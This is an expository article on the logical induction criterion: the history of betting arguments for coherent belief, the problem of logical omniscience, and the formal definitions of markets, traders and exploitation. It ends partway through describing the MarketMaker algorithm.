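# The Logical Induction Criterion: Unexploitability by Efficient Traders as a Standard of Coherence for Beliefs and Preferences

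## Betting arguments for coherence, and why they assume unlimited computing (1926–2015)

The logical induction criterion is a standard for judging how a reasoner with limited computing power assigns probabilities to statements of logic and mathematics. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in *Logical Induction* (2016). The criterion treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a betting market. Roughly, the reasoner meets it if no trading strategy that a computer can work out quickly makes unlimited profit from those prices at limited risk.

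The criterion belongs to a family of arguments that began in 1926. In each argument, an agent finds every one of a series of bets or trades acceptable, but together they guarantee it a loss. This is taken to show that the agent's beliefs or preferences were flawed from the start, and so to support the requirement that they be coherent. Beliefs are coherent if they obey the laws of probability, and preferences are coherent if they amount to maximising the expected value of some utility function (a numerical score for outcomes).

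### Dutch books

A belief can be expressed as a bet using a ticket that pays $1 if some statement A is true and nothing if it is false. An agent that gives A a probability of 60% will buy or sell the ticket for 60 cents. Suppose the agent gives 60% to "it will rain tomorrow" and also 60% to "it will not rain tomorrow". A bookie sells the agent one ticket on each, for $1.20 in all. Exactly one ticket pays, so the agent collects $1 and loses 20 cents whether or not it rains. A set of bets that are each acceptable at the agent's own odds, but together lose money whatever happens, is called a Dutch book.

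The agent also loses money if its prices are too low. If it values each ticket at 40 cents, the bookie buys both for 80 cents and collects the dollar. Only prices that add up to $1 prevent the bookie from making a guaranteed profit, and this is the law that the probabilities of A and not-A sum to one.

The other laws of probability follow from the same kind of argument. Suppose two statements cannot both be true, and the agent prices their tickets at 30 and 40 cents but a ticket on "one or the other" at 60 cents. The bookie buys the combined ticket for 60 cents, sells the two single ones for 70, and keeps 10 cents whatever happens, because the combined ticket pays exactly what the bookie owes on the single ones. Or suppose A implies B, and the agent prices A at 50 cents and B at 30. The bookie sells the agent A, buys B, and keeps at least 20 cents, because B pays whenever A does. To avoid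 a sure loss, an agent must never give a statement a higher probability than anything that follows from it. This last rule causes most of the problems described below.

In an essay written in 1926 and published in 1931, the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey observed that a cunning bettor could exploit anyone whose degrees of belief broke the laws of probability. The underlying fault is that such a person values the same option differently depending on how an offer is worded. The argument therefore applies even to someone who sensibly declines to bet, because declining saves their money but doesn't resolve the conflict between their valuations.

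In the 1930s the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, apparently working independently, defined coherence as the avoidance of sure loss and proved that a coherent agent's prices must obey the laws of probability. Conversely, an agent whose prices obey those laws avoids sure loss. If the prices come from a probability distribution over possible worlds, every ticket costs exactly its average payout. Any finite bundle of bets then has an average gain of zero, so it cannot lose in every world.

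### Money pumps

The counterpart for preferences is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable by the agent's own preferences, that leaves it worse off by those same preferences. Suppose an agent prefers an apple to an orange, an orange to a pear, and a pear to an apple, and will pay 10 cents to swap a fruit for one it prefers. It starts with an apple and pays 10 cents to swap it for a pear, 10 cents to swap the pear for an orange, and 10 cents to swap the orange for an apple. It now has an apple again and is 30 cents poorer. Its preferences give it no reason to stop, and if it started with $20, it has 20 cents left after 66 rounds.

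In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published a theorem about preferences among lotteries, meaning gambles with known probabilities. One of its conditions is that the preferences have no cycles. The others are that the agent can rank any two lotteries, that small enough changes in the odds never overturn a strict preference, and that mixing the same third lottery, in the same proportion, into both sides of a comparison leaves the ranking unchanged. Under these conditions, one can assign a number to each outcome so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number. If a concert scores 1, a dinner 0.6 and an evening at home 0, the agent will give up a certain dinner for a gamble between concert and home only when the chance of the concert exceeds 60%.

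The money pump is an argument for accepting one of that proof's premises, but the proof itself does not involve a bookie. After 2018, writers on AI revived a dispute over how much such theorems establish about real agents.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. Leonard Savage, an American statistician, derived probabilities and utilities together from preferences in a 1954 book. In *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox, and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities*, the historian of economics Zappia traces the standard economic assumption that individuals maximise expected utility to von Neumann and Morgenstern, and credits Savage with showing why individuals should behave as though their beliefs were subjective probabilities.

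### The millionth digit of π

The laws of probability apply to every logical relation between statements, from obvious ones, such as that rain and no rain exclude each other, to ones that nobody has worked out. The betting argument therefore has the strange implication that a person's odds must respect even the relations that nobody has worked out.

In *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, the British statistician Good (1950) used the claim that the millionth digit of π is a 7 to illustrate the problem. Nobody had calculated that digit, and the natural probability, at least for betting, was about one in ten. But Good admitted that his own theory, like most others, forced him to reject this judgment. Arithmetic either proves or disproves the claim, so its probability has to be 1 or 0.

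If the agent prices the ticket at 10 cents, a bookie who has calculated the digit can make a Dutch book with a single ticket. If the digit is not a 7, the bookie sells the agent the ticket, and the agent loses 10 cents in every possible world, since π is the same in all of them. If the digit is a 7, the bookie buys the ticket for 10 cents and collects $1, again in every possible world. Garrabrant and colleagues reach the same result through the rule about implication. If the digit is a 7, that fact follows from arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. A perfectly coherent reasoner must therefore be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

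Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience, which means knowing every logical consequence of what one knows. Eells explained in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* (1990) that the bookie in the classical argument needs no more information about the world than the agent has, only the logical and mathematical skill to spot the flaw. This makes the argument forceful in the case of the rain tickets, because the agent cannot blame the loss on ignorance of the weather. In the case of π, however, it means that an agent must match any calculation that anyone could ever perform, instantly and without using any computing resources.

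Ordinary probability theory cannot represent the uncertainty of someone who has not yet finished a calculation. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a computer whose program we know but whose output we do not. If the output depends on a coin toss we did not see, thinking will not help, but once we observe the coin we can use Bayes' theorem to revise our beliefs. If the output instead depends on whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, there is nothing to observe, and we can only make progress by thinking.

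Savage returned to the point in 1967, seventeen years after Good, as a difficulty for his own theory. To comply fully with the theory, someone required to bet money on a remote digit of π would have to compute that digit, even if the computing cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking or whether the attempt would lead to paradox. The philosopher Hacking quoted the passage at the head of a reply that same year, and answered that the difficulty was entirely general and not specific to π.

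### Weaker rules for limited agents

Good had already tried a repair by restricting one of his axioms, which gave equivalent statements the same probability. He proposed to apply it only when "you have seen" that the statements are equivalent. A body of beliefs that leads to a contradiction then becomes unreasonable only when its owner finds the contradiction. Good thought the change was useful as well as honest, because chess players and applied mathematicians constantly rely on theorems they have not proved. Applied mathematicians, for example, assume that a convergent sequence has nearly reached its limit because its last three terms are close together.

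The amended axiom is weak because it permits a price of 10 cents or 90 cents until someone computes the digit. Garrabrant and colleagues make the same objection to all proposals that relax the laws of probability until a proof arrives, because these proposals leave open what the probabilities should be in the meantime.

Hacking's reply to Savage, "Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability", took the same approach further by replacing logical possibility in the axioms with personal possibility. A sentence is personally possible for you if you do not know it to be false. You then have to give a sentence probability 1 only if you know it is true, and you have to add the probabilities of two sentences only if you know that they exclude each other. Hacking uses "know" in a strict sense, so a person may know p, know that p implies q, and know the rule that leads from the two to q, but still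 not know q because they have not put these together. Hacking adjusted the betting argument to match by letting the agent face only a bookie who knows no more than the agent does about logic or matters of fact.

Eells showed that, under this concession, if an agent has not noticed an incoherence in its own beliefs, the permitted bookie has not noticed it either, so no Dutch book follows. An agent then counts as rational as long as it is unaware that it is incoherent. Even the agent with two 60-cent tickets would pass if it never compared the two prices. Eells concluded that Hacking's approach "simply requires too little", because it lets each agent decide how complicated a logical fact must be before missing it is excusable.

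The philosopher Daniel Garber (1983) proposed a rival standard that required certainty about every truth that depends only on "and", "or" and "not", but not about truths that depend on other logical structure. Eells objected that this demanded too much, because some of the required truths are too long for anyone to recognise, and too little, because it left out obvious truths such as "for all x, if x is F then x is F".

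Both philosophers had a practical reason to care, because an account of scientific evidence needs reasoners who can learn logical facts. Astronomers knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein's theory of gravitation, but the discovery that the theory accounts for the anomaly still counted heavily in its favour. A logically omniscient scientist could not have made this discovery, because they would have seen the connection as soon as the theory was proposed.

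Eells concluded from these failures that the line between the logical facts an agent must see and those it may miss should depend on how complex the facts are. Eells's alternative was that rationality should come in objective degrees that depend on where the line falls for a given agent. Both options require a measure of complexity, which Eells did not supply.

From the late 1990s on, Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane of Carnegie Mellon University developed a theory of degrees of incoherence. They measured an agent's incoherence by the loss a bookie can guarantee, divided by the amount at stake. Without the division, an agent could double its incoherence by doubling its bets. If the stake is what the agent puts up, then an agent that pays 60 cents each for two tickets, exactly one of which will pay $1, loses 20 cents out of $1.20, a rate of one sixth. An agent that pays 51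 cents each for the same tickets loses 2 cents out of $1.02, about 2%. The measure distinguishes these two agents, which classical theory simply classes as incoherent, and this is useful to anyone who has to tolerate small errors.

But the scale measures only the size of a mistake, not how hard it is to find. An agent that pays 10 cents to bet on the wrong value for a digit of π is certain to lose all 10 cents, so its rate of loss is 100%. By this measure, a reasonable guess about an uncomputed digit is far worse than assigning 60% probability to rain and 60% to no rain.

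### Polynomial time

Computer scientists did have a theory of difficulty, computational complexity theory, which studies how the number of steps a problem requires grows with its size n. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if that number grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. At n = 100, an algorithm that takes n² steps needs 10,000, while one whose steps grow exponentially, as 2ⁿ, needs about 10³⁰. A machine that performs a billion steps a second would take about 40 trillion years to run the exponential algorithm.

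In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson argued that this distinction belongs in the theory of knowledge. By convention, "efficient" means polynomial, and Aaronson acknowledges that this has odd results. An algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps counts as efficient but is useless, while one whose steps grow as 1.00000001ⁿ counts as inefficient but would run well on any problem of ordinary size. The convention survives because such cases seldom come up in practice, the class of efficient algorithms hardly depends on the details of the machine, and an efficient algorithm that calls another efficient algorithm is still efficient.

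The same distinction affects how we understand some famous limits on mathematics. In a 1956 letter to von Neumann, Kurt Gödel asked how hard it is to decide whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. A computer can always decide this by trying every string of up to n symbols, but Aaronson remarks that with n = 1,000 the stars will have burned out long before the search ends. A bookie who looked for logical errors this way would be certain to succeed with unlimited time, but could not finish the search in practice.

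Aaronson borrows an example about knowledge from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Most people can confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591, since it equals 40² − 3², but the same people get stuck when asked for the prime factors of 1591, although the answer is the same fact. This makes no sense if knowledge is a set of facts closed under logic. Aaronson suggests that knowing something often means having a method that answers an infinite family of questions in reasonable time. People have a fast method for multiplying, but the best factoring method Aaronson could cite takes a number of steps that grows roughly as 2 to the power of the cube root of n for an n-digit number.

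Aaronson points out several holes in this. A single question belongs to many families. "Is 432,150 a composite number?" is hard as a question about large numbers but trivial as a question about numbers that end in 0. Statements about growth also don't strictly imply anything about a single case. Perfect play on the ordinary 8 × 8 chessboard would take something like 10⁶⁰ steps, which is a constant and therefore, formally, efficient. Aaronson replies that such absurd constants are rare enough for the theory to keep its explanatory value until somebody shows otherwise. He thinks complexity theory has solved only a limiting case of the problem of logical omniscience, in which the questions grow without bound. The 2016 criterion shares the strength and the weakness of that position, and Garrabrant and colleagues name the essay among their inspirations.

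### Probabilities on sentences, and an impossibility

Logicians, meanwhile, attached probabilities directly to the sentences of a formal language, in a line of work that Garrabrant and colleagues trace through Jerzy Łoś (1955) and Haim Gaifman (1964). Gaifman defined when such an assignment is coherent. Among other conditions, theorems get probability 1, contradictions get 0, and no sentence gets a higher probability than its consequences. No computer can hold such a state of belief today, but one may approach it by printing a guess for each sentence and revising the guesses forever so that each one converges. A state of belief that some program approaches in this way has a computable approximation.

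Coherence in the limit is a weak requirement by itself. Suppose a program's output on the input 7 is not yet known. A reasoner could assign 100% probability both to the claim that the output is 0 and to the claim that it is 1, correct itself only when the program finishes, and still be coherent in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues use this case to argue that a good reasoner should notice the conflict long before it can run the program. A reasoner that did not notice would be open to a very simple Dutch book until the program finished.

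So researchers looked for further conditions, and some of the most attractive concern generalisation. Gaifman proposed that as a reasoner sees instances of a universal claim that eventually cover every case, its belief in the claim should approach certainty. For example, a reasoner that watches a program that never halts for more and more steps should grow steadily surer that it will run for ever, and be certain in the limit. Another condition, non-dogmatism, forbids probabilities stuck at 0 or 1 for statements that nobody can prove or disprove.

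As far as Garrabrant and colleagues know, Abram Demski (2012) was the first to formally state a stronger version. It requires some fixed positive probability for every consistent theory whose axioms a computer can list, even if there are infinitely many, as in ordinary arithmetic. Demski's construction builds a random theory one sentence at a time, favouring short sentences and rejecting any that contradict those already chosen. A statement's probability is the chance that it ends up in the theory. Marcus Hutter and co-authors (2013) defined a distribution that also has Gaifman's property, but no program can approximate it.

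Will Sawin and Demski proved in 2013 that this was not specific to the construction. No state of belief that is non-dogmatic, satisfies Gaifman's condition on universal claims, and is coherent even in a very weak sense has a computable approximation. Suppose a reasoner with a computable approximation comes to believe every true statement of the form "for every x, some property holds", where a computer can check each instance. It will end up giving probability zero to some true statement one level more complex, of the form "for every x there is a y". Even a computer with unlimited time to revise its guesses could not approximate beliefs that meet all three conditions, so anyone who wanted a computable reasoner had to give up at least one of them, and Garrabrant and colleagues gave up Gaifman's.

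They also collected seventeen conditions that earlier writers had asked of a reasoner about logic, from good calibration to sensible answers about impossible suppositions. Some of these conditions exclude others, so the list cannot settle what good reasoning is. De Finetti's argument was appealing because it derived the laws of probability from a single test, but no comparable test existed for reasoners that a computer could run. Such a test would have to fail an agent that misprices bets on rain but pass one that assigns a probability of 10% to a particular value of a digit nobody can feasibly compute. Hacking had limited the bookie to what the agent knows. The bookie's computing time could also be limited, but by 2015 nobody had turned that limit into a criterion and shown that a program could meet it.

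## The logical induction criterion of 2016, defined step by step

Garrabrant and colleagues turned the limit on the bookie's computing time into a definition. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Such a market is called a logical inductor. The terms "market", "deductive process", "efficiently computable", "trader" and "exploits" each have an exact meaning here.

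### The market

The market is the reasoner's own probabilities, read as prices. The reasoner thinks in rounds, called days and numbered n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. On each day, it gives every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, a price between 0 and 1. A price of 0.75 means that the reasoner will buy or sell a $1 ticket on the sentence, called a share, for 75 cents. A market is any infinite sequence of such price lists that a single program can compute.

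The definitions so far don't require the prices to be sensible. A program that prices every sentence at 50 cents forever counts as a market, and so does one that prices "1 + 1 = 2" at zero.

Garrabrant and colleagues picture the market as a large spreadsheet with a row for each sentence and a column for each day, which the reasoner fills in one column at a time. They have the reasoner write out its beliefs to separate what it already believes from what it could work out with more computing. Most people know immediately that "1 + 1 is even" is true, but if the sentence contains a long row of ones, they have to count. Until the reasoner has counted and entered the result, it has to trade at whatever price is in the cell.

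### The deductive process and the plausible worlds

The deductive process determines what the shares are worth. It is a computable list of established sentences that grows from day to day. The list is finite each day, and no sentence ever leaves it. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem that has a proof of at most n characters from the Peano axioms, the usual axioms for whole numbers. Garrabrant and colleagues also compare the process to a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to a curated database. A good reasoner should give sentences reasonable prices before they reach the list.

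On any given day the list leaves most sentences undecided, so a trader's shares do not yet have a definite value. The definition therefore values them in many possible worlds. A world assigns true or false to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes every sentence on that day's list true. In a plausible world, A and not-A have opposite truth values, and "A or B" is true exactly when at least one of its parts is.

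A plausible world may still contain errors that take more logic to find. For example, "1 + 1 = 2" can be false in a plausible world, and the thousandth digit of π can be both 3 and 8, until the list rules these errors out. As the list grows, fewer worlds remain plausible.

The standard is this loose so that a program can apply it. To check whether an assignment of truth values to finitely many sentences is plausible, the program breaks the sentences into their basic parts and tries every combination of true and false. No program can decide in general whether an assignment is consistent with everything that follows from the axioms of arithmetic. Garber had used the same distinction to specify which truths an agent must be certain of, but the 2016 definition uses it only to value a trader's shares. The reasoner's own prices may break even these simple rules, although the reasoner can lose money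 as a result.

### A day's trade

A trader's order for day n names some sentences φ₁, φ₂ and so on, with a quantity ξ₁, ξ₂ and so on for each. If pₙ(φ) stands for the price of φ on day n, the whole trade is

Tₙ = Σᵢ ξᵢ · (φᵢ − pₙ(φᵢ)).

The bracket represents the purchase of one share. The trader pays the price and receives φᵢ, which is worth 1 in worlds where the sentence is true and 0 where it is false. A negative quantity means the trader sells. Suppose a trader buys three shares of φ at 40 cents and sells two shares of ψ at 30 cents. It pays $1.20 and receives 60 cents, so the trade is −0.60 + 3φ − 2ψ. If φ is true and ψ is false, the trader gains $2.40. If φ is false and ψ is true, it loses $2.60. If we replace φ and ψ with their prices that day, the total is zero. This holds for every trade, so every trade is fair according to the reasoner's own probabilities.

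Each quantity ξ is a formula that can refer to any price up to and including that day's, so a trader can buy more of a share the cheaper it gets. The formula may use prices, fractions, addition, multiplication, the larger of two values, and the expression 1/max(1, x), which allows division but never by zero. For example, max(0, p₆(φ) − p₇(ψ)) gives 0.3 shares if φ cost 50 cents on day 6 and ψ cost 20 cents on day 7, and none if φ was the cheaper of the two. Every such formula is continuous, so the quantity never jumps when a price moves slightly.

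Garrabrant and colleagues use these formulas to write a trade between φ and not-not-φ, two sentences that always have the same truth value. On day 5 the trade is

[p₅(¬¬φ) − p₅(φ)] · (φ − p₅(φ)) + [p₅(φ) − p₅(¬¬φ)] · (¬¬φ − p₅(¬¬φ)),

where ¬¬φ means not-not-φ. Suppose φ costs 40 cents and not-not-φ costs 60 cents. The first square bracket is 0.2, so the trader buys a fifth of a share of φ for 8 cents. The second is −0.2, so it sells a fifth of a share of not-not-φ for 12 cents. The two holdings cancel in every plausible world, and the trader keeps 4 cents. If the prices were the other way round, the same formula would buy not-not-φ and sell φ, again for a gain of 4 cents. In general the trader gains the square of the price gap and risks nothing.

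### The trader

A trader is a sequence of such strategies, one for each day. It is efficiently computable if some program, given n, outputs the strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.

The time limit applies only to writing the strategy. The program does not have to compute the day's prices, because the strategy is a formula that takes them as inputs later. A trader can therefore react to prices that took far longer to compute than its own time limit allows.

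### Exploitation

Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, a trader buys one share a day, and the sentence first appears on the deductive process's list on day 10. By the end of day 9, the trader has spent $4.50 on nine shares. Worlds in which "1 + 1 = 2" is false are still plausible, so the trader could be down $4.50 or up $4.50. From day 10 on, the sentence is true in every plausible world, and each share is worth $1. The trader is ahead by $5 on day 10, $50 on day 100 and $500 on day 1,000. Its possible loss never exceeds $4.50, but its gains grow without limit.

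The general definition collects all the values that the trader's holdings could have, over all days and all worlds plausible on those days:

{ W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ) : n = 1, 2, 3, …, and W is a world plausible on day n }.

Here W(…) is the value of the holdings, including cash, in world W. The trader exploits the market if this set is bounded below but not above. The lower bound can be any fixed amount, so a trader that risks a million dollars still exploits the market if its possible gains are unlimited.

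A trader can exploit a market even if no share it holds ever pays out. Suppose that the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but do not prove either φ or ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten shares of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Its net worth depends on the world:

| φ | ψ | Value of the shares | Net worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | $20 | +$15 |
| true | false | $10 | +$5 |
| false | true | $10 | +$5 |
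| false | false | $0 | −$5 |

When the deductive process lists "φ or ψ", the worlds in the last row stop being plausible. The trader is now at least $5 ahead in every world that remains, although neither φ nor ψ will ever appear on the list. If the market keeps offering these prices, the trader exploits it by continuing to buy.

If the definition counted only cash from settled sentences, a reasoner could give incoherent prices to sentences that nobody can prove or disprove, and no trader could profit from the mistake.

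### Why the risk must be limited

Without the lower bound, no market could satisfy the criterion. If the axioms neither prove nor disprove a sentence φ, worlds where φ is true and worlds where it is false both stay plausible forever. Suppose one trader buys a share of φ every day and another sells one. If the price is 30 cents, the buyer gains 70 cents in worlds where φ is true, and the seller gains 30 cents in worlds where it is false. These gains add up to $1 a day whatever the price, so at least one of the traders has possible gains that grow without limit. But neither has found a flaw in the prices, since each is only betting more and more on one side of an open question. With the lower bound, a trader whose possible losses also grow without limit does not count as exploiting the market.

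The bound also excludes some traders that profit in every round. Suppose the price of a sentence swings between 40 and 60 cents forever. A trader buys 10 shares at the low price and sells them at the high one, then does the same with 100 shares, then 1,000, and so on. While it holds the 100 shares, it has $2 of past profit and $40 at stake, and while it holds the 1,000 shares, it has $22 of past profit and $400 at stake. Its worst plausible net worth falls without limit, so it does not exploit the market. A more cautious trader that never owns more than one share does exploit the market, because it earns 20 cents per swing at bounded risk.

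The limit on risk can also force a trader to wait until the deductive process has settled one bet before it places the next. For example, a trader may have a fast method for producing true sentences whose proofs are very long. If it bought one share a day, its unsettled bets would accumulate faster than the process could confirm them, and in some plausible worlds its debt would grow each day.

### Why the gain must be unlimited

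The criterion allows efficient traders to make some guaranteed profits, because a limit on computing time cannot keep any particular fact out of a trader's program. For every digit of π, there is a trader whose program already contains the correct value, so it runs in almost no time. If the reasoner prices each possible value of the digit at 10 cents, this trader buys one share of the correct value and gains 90 cents once the deductive process lists the answer. Preventing every such profit would require pricing every theorem at $1 from the first day, which again amounts to logical omniscience.

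However, no program can contain infinitely many unrelated answers, so to profit without end, a trader needs a method that keeps producing good bets, and the time limit restricts which methods it can use. Consider the sentences "digit number 2ⁿ of π is a 7", one for each day n. (The position has to grow this quickly because a program can compute the nth digit in time polynomial in n.) If no polynomial-time method predicts these digits better than chance, no efficient trader can exploit a reasoner by betting against its price of 10 cents for each sentence. If such a method exists, the reasoner has to learn to match it.

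Whether a reasoner meets the criterion therefore depends on how it responds to infinite families of questions, which is how Aaronson suggested assessing knowledge in general. The criterion does not limit the price of any single sentence on any single day.

Errors that shrink but never vanish can still make a market exploitable. Suppose the price gap between φ and not-not-φ shrinks as 1/n, so that it is 10 cents on day 10 and 1 cent on day 100. The trader that gains the square of the gap each day earns less than $1.65 in total, because the sum of 1/n² over all n is π²/6, so it does not exploit the market. But a trader that trades n times as much on day n gains 1/n dollars that day at no risk, and its total gain grows without limit. To satisfy the criterion, the market has to close the gap faster than 1/n.

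### Why traders must be continuous

The rule that quantities may not jump deals with sentences that refer to their own prices. A program computes the market's prices, and arithmetic can describe programs. Gödel's method for self-reference therefore gives, for each day n, a sentence χ that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 50 cents.

Suppose a trader could buy one share of χ if the price is below 50 cents and sell one share otherwise. At a price of 49 cents, χ is true and the trader gains 51 cents. At 50 cents, χ is false and the trader keeps the 50 cents it received for a worthless share. The trader gains at least 50 cents at any price. It could repeat this with a new sentence each time the deductive process settled the last one, so it would exploit every market. The reasoner would not be at fault, because no price could have avoided the loss.

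To switch from buying to selling, a continuous trader must pass through a price at which it trades nothing. Suppose it buys one share at 49 cents or less, sells one share at 51 cents or more, and changes the quantity steadily in between. At 49.9 cents it buys a tenth of a share and gains about 5 cents. At 49.99 cents it buys a hundredth of a share and gains half a cent. At 50 cents it trades nothing. The reasoner can keep this trader's total profit finite by moving its price for successive sentences towards 50 cents quickly enough. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's prices for such sentences converge to 50 cents.

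Oscar Cunningham, commenting on Yuan's *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016), explains the rule with a threshold of 60%. A trader who wants to bet for a statement when its probability is above 60% and against it otherwise must move gradually from one bet to the other within some small interval around 60%. The trader can make the interval as narrow as they like, and can narrow it further every day. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret this as a limit on precision, meaning that a trader sees the prices but cannot react to arbitrarily small differences in them.

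Continuity guarantees that for any one trader there are prices at which that trader has nothing to gain. The algorithm that satisfies the criterion relies on this guarantee to set its prices.

### Why polynomial time, and what could replace it

The definition needs some limit on the traders' computing time, because with enough time a trader could get around the continuity rule. It could run the market's own program in advance to find the price of χ that day, and so learn whether χ is true. It could then place an order to buy or sell one share. The quantity in that order is a constant, which is a continuous function of the prices, so the rule permits it. Every computable market can therefore be exploited by some computable trader. A logical inductor also cannot compute all its prices in polynomial time, because an efficient trader would then have time to do the same calculation.

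Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time for convenience, since combinations of efficient programs remain efficient, which simplifies their proofs. They note that a stricter limit, such as n² steps, would allow reasoners that run faster but learn fewer patterns. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter presentation of the same work, says that polynomial time "is not crucial to the definition".

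A short technical note, *Logical Inductors contain Logical Inductors over other complexity classes*, calls the choice of limit "rather arbitrary" and proves a connection between the different limits. We can build a new market by keeping only an ordinary logical inductor's prices for days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, where the nth number is 2 to the power of 2ⁿ. We renumber these days 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, and thin out the deductive process in the same way. Even traders whose computing time grows exponentially cannot exploit the new market.

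To see why, suppose that an exponential-time trader exploited the thinned-out market. The original day numbers grow so fast that a polynomial in them eventually exceeds the number of steps that trader needs. A polynomial-time trader could therefore imitate it on those days and do nothing on the others. This imitator would exploit the original market, which is impossible because that market is a logical inductor.

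The stronger guarantee requires a long wait, since day 5 of the new market is day 4,294,967,296 of the old one. The converse of the theorem is false, because a market can withstand exponential-time traders on the sparse days while its prices on the days in between never converge.

### A flaw in the time allowance

The 2016 definition measures a trader's time by the day number n alone, regardless of how much the deductive process has output by then. A trader's program receives only n, not that output, and its strategy responds only to prices.

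This does little harm as long as the deductive process is computable. A trader can run the program that generates the list, a little further each day, and so learn what is on the list after some delay. But some streams of facts, such as a camera's readings or the results of coin tosses, do not come from any program that a trader could run. The original definition therefore has to require a computable deductive process, which excludes a reasoner that learns from random or uncomputable observations.

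Researchers later proposed a repair in which the trader receives all the sentences the deductive process has output by day n − 1 and uses them to write its strategy for day n. The trader counts as efficient if its computing time is polynomial in the sum of n and the total length of those sentences. If the sentences total a million symbols on day 10, a trader limited to the square of that sum can take about a trillion steps. The old limit of n² allowed only 100, too few to read the sentences.

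The repaired definition covers a reasoner attached to a sensor that produces one bit a day. The language gets a new symbol S, where S(n) means the nth bit is 1, and on day n the deductive process lists either S(n) or its negation. Traders see all the earlier bits and bet on the next one. The definition of exploitation and the algorithm that satisfies the criterion need only routine changes.

### How this weakens the Dutch book condition

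The classical condition forbids any set of bets that is certain to lose the reasoner money, however small the loss and however hard the bets are to find. The criterion relaxes this condition in three ways. It considers only bets made by a polynomial-time trader. It allows the reasoner to lose any finite amount to each such trader. And it counts a trader as exploiting the reasoner only if the trader's losses stay bounded in every plausible world, including logically impossible worlds that the deductive process has not yet ruled out.

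An agent that prices both a statement and its negation at 60 cents forever still fails the criterion, because a simple trader can take 20 cents from it every day. But an agent that makes this mistake for 1,000 days and then corrects it loses only $200 to this trader. Any trader's profit over a finite number of days is finite, so the mistake does not by itself violate the criterion.

The criterion is stricter than the Dutch book condition in one respect, although Garrabrant and colleagues describe it as a weakening of that condition. A Dutch book has to make money in every possible world, whereas an exploiting trader needs unlimited gains only in some plausible worlds, as long as its losses are bounded in all of them. Suppose the axioms neither prove nor disprove φ, and its price falls towards zero. A trader buys one share when the price reaches 50 cents, another at 25 cents, another at 12.5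 cents, and so on. It never spends more than $1, but it collects an unlimited number of shares. Worlds in which φ is true remain plausible for ever, so its possible gains are unlimited.

This trader exploits the market without holding a Dutch book, since it loses its dollar if φ is false. The classical condition allows a price of zero for a statement that might be true, because the agent is not certain to lose money. Coherent prices can therefore violate the criterion, even if they never change.

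## The algorithm that satisfies the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues construct a program and prove that it meets the criterion for any computable deductive process. One subroutine, MarketMaker, sets prices that a single trader cannot profit from. TradingFirm combines all efficient traders into that single trader, and Budgeter makes this possible by capping each trader's losses.

### MarketMaker: prices that defeat one trader

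MarketMaker receives a trader's order for the day and returns a price list. Because the order is a formula, MarketMaker can calculate how the trader would respond to any prices before setting them. It looks for prices at which the trader gains almost nothing, no matter which sentences are true.

Suppose a trader demands 2·(0.7 − p) shares of one sentence at price p. If MarketMaker sets the price at 70 cents, the trader orders nothing, so it cannot gain. Some traders place an order at every price. If a trader always buys one share, MarketMaker can set the price at $1, because the share will never be worth more than that. If a trader always sells, MarketMaker can set the price at zero, because the share will never be worth less.

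When the market prices only one sentence, a safe price always exists. If the trader does not buy at a price of zero, zero is safe. If it does not sell at $1, $1 is safe. Otherwise it buys at zero and sells at $1, and because its order changes continuously with the price, it must order nothing at some price in between, which is therefore safe.

With several sentences, a trader's order for one may depend on the price of another. Suppose a trader buys p(ψ) − p(φ) shares of φ and 1 − p(φ) − p(ψ) shares of ψ. A change in either price changes both orders, so MarketMaker has to find the two prices together. Pricing each at 50 cents is safe because the trader then buys no shares of either.

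The general proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. If a continuous rule sends every point of a cube to a point of the same cube, the theorem guarantees that the rule leaves at least one point where it was. A list of prices for m sentences is a point in an m-dimensional cube whose sides run from 0 to 1. The proof applies the theorem to the rule

new price of φ = max(0, min(1, p(φ) + T(φ))),

where T(φ) is the number of shares of φ that the trader would buy at the current prices, or minus the number it would sell. Adding a number of shares to a price makes no economic sense, and Garrabrant and colleagues admit that this is odd, but it gives the right result. At a point that the rule does not move, the trader can be buying φ only if the price is already $1, and selling φ only if the price is already zero. Its gain on each sentence, T(φ) times the payout minus the price, is therefore zero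 or less in every world.

Brouwer's theorem gives no method for finding the fixed point. Applying the rule repeatedly may never reach it. With the demand 2·(0.7 − p), a price of 60 cents moves to 80, then back to 60, and keeps alternating. The point may also be irrational. A trader that demands 1 − 2p² shares orders nothing only when p is 1/√2, about 0.7071.

MarketMaker therefore searches by brute force for approximate prices, at which the trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n. It goes through all lists of rational prices one by one and tests each against every combination of true and false for the sentences in the trader's order. Each test ends because there are finitely many combinations.

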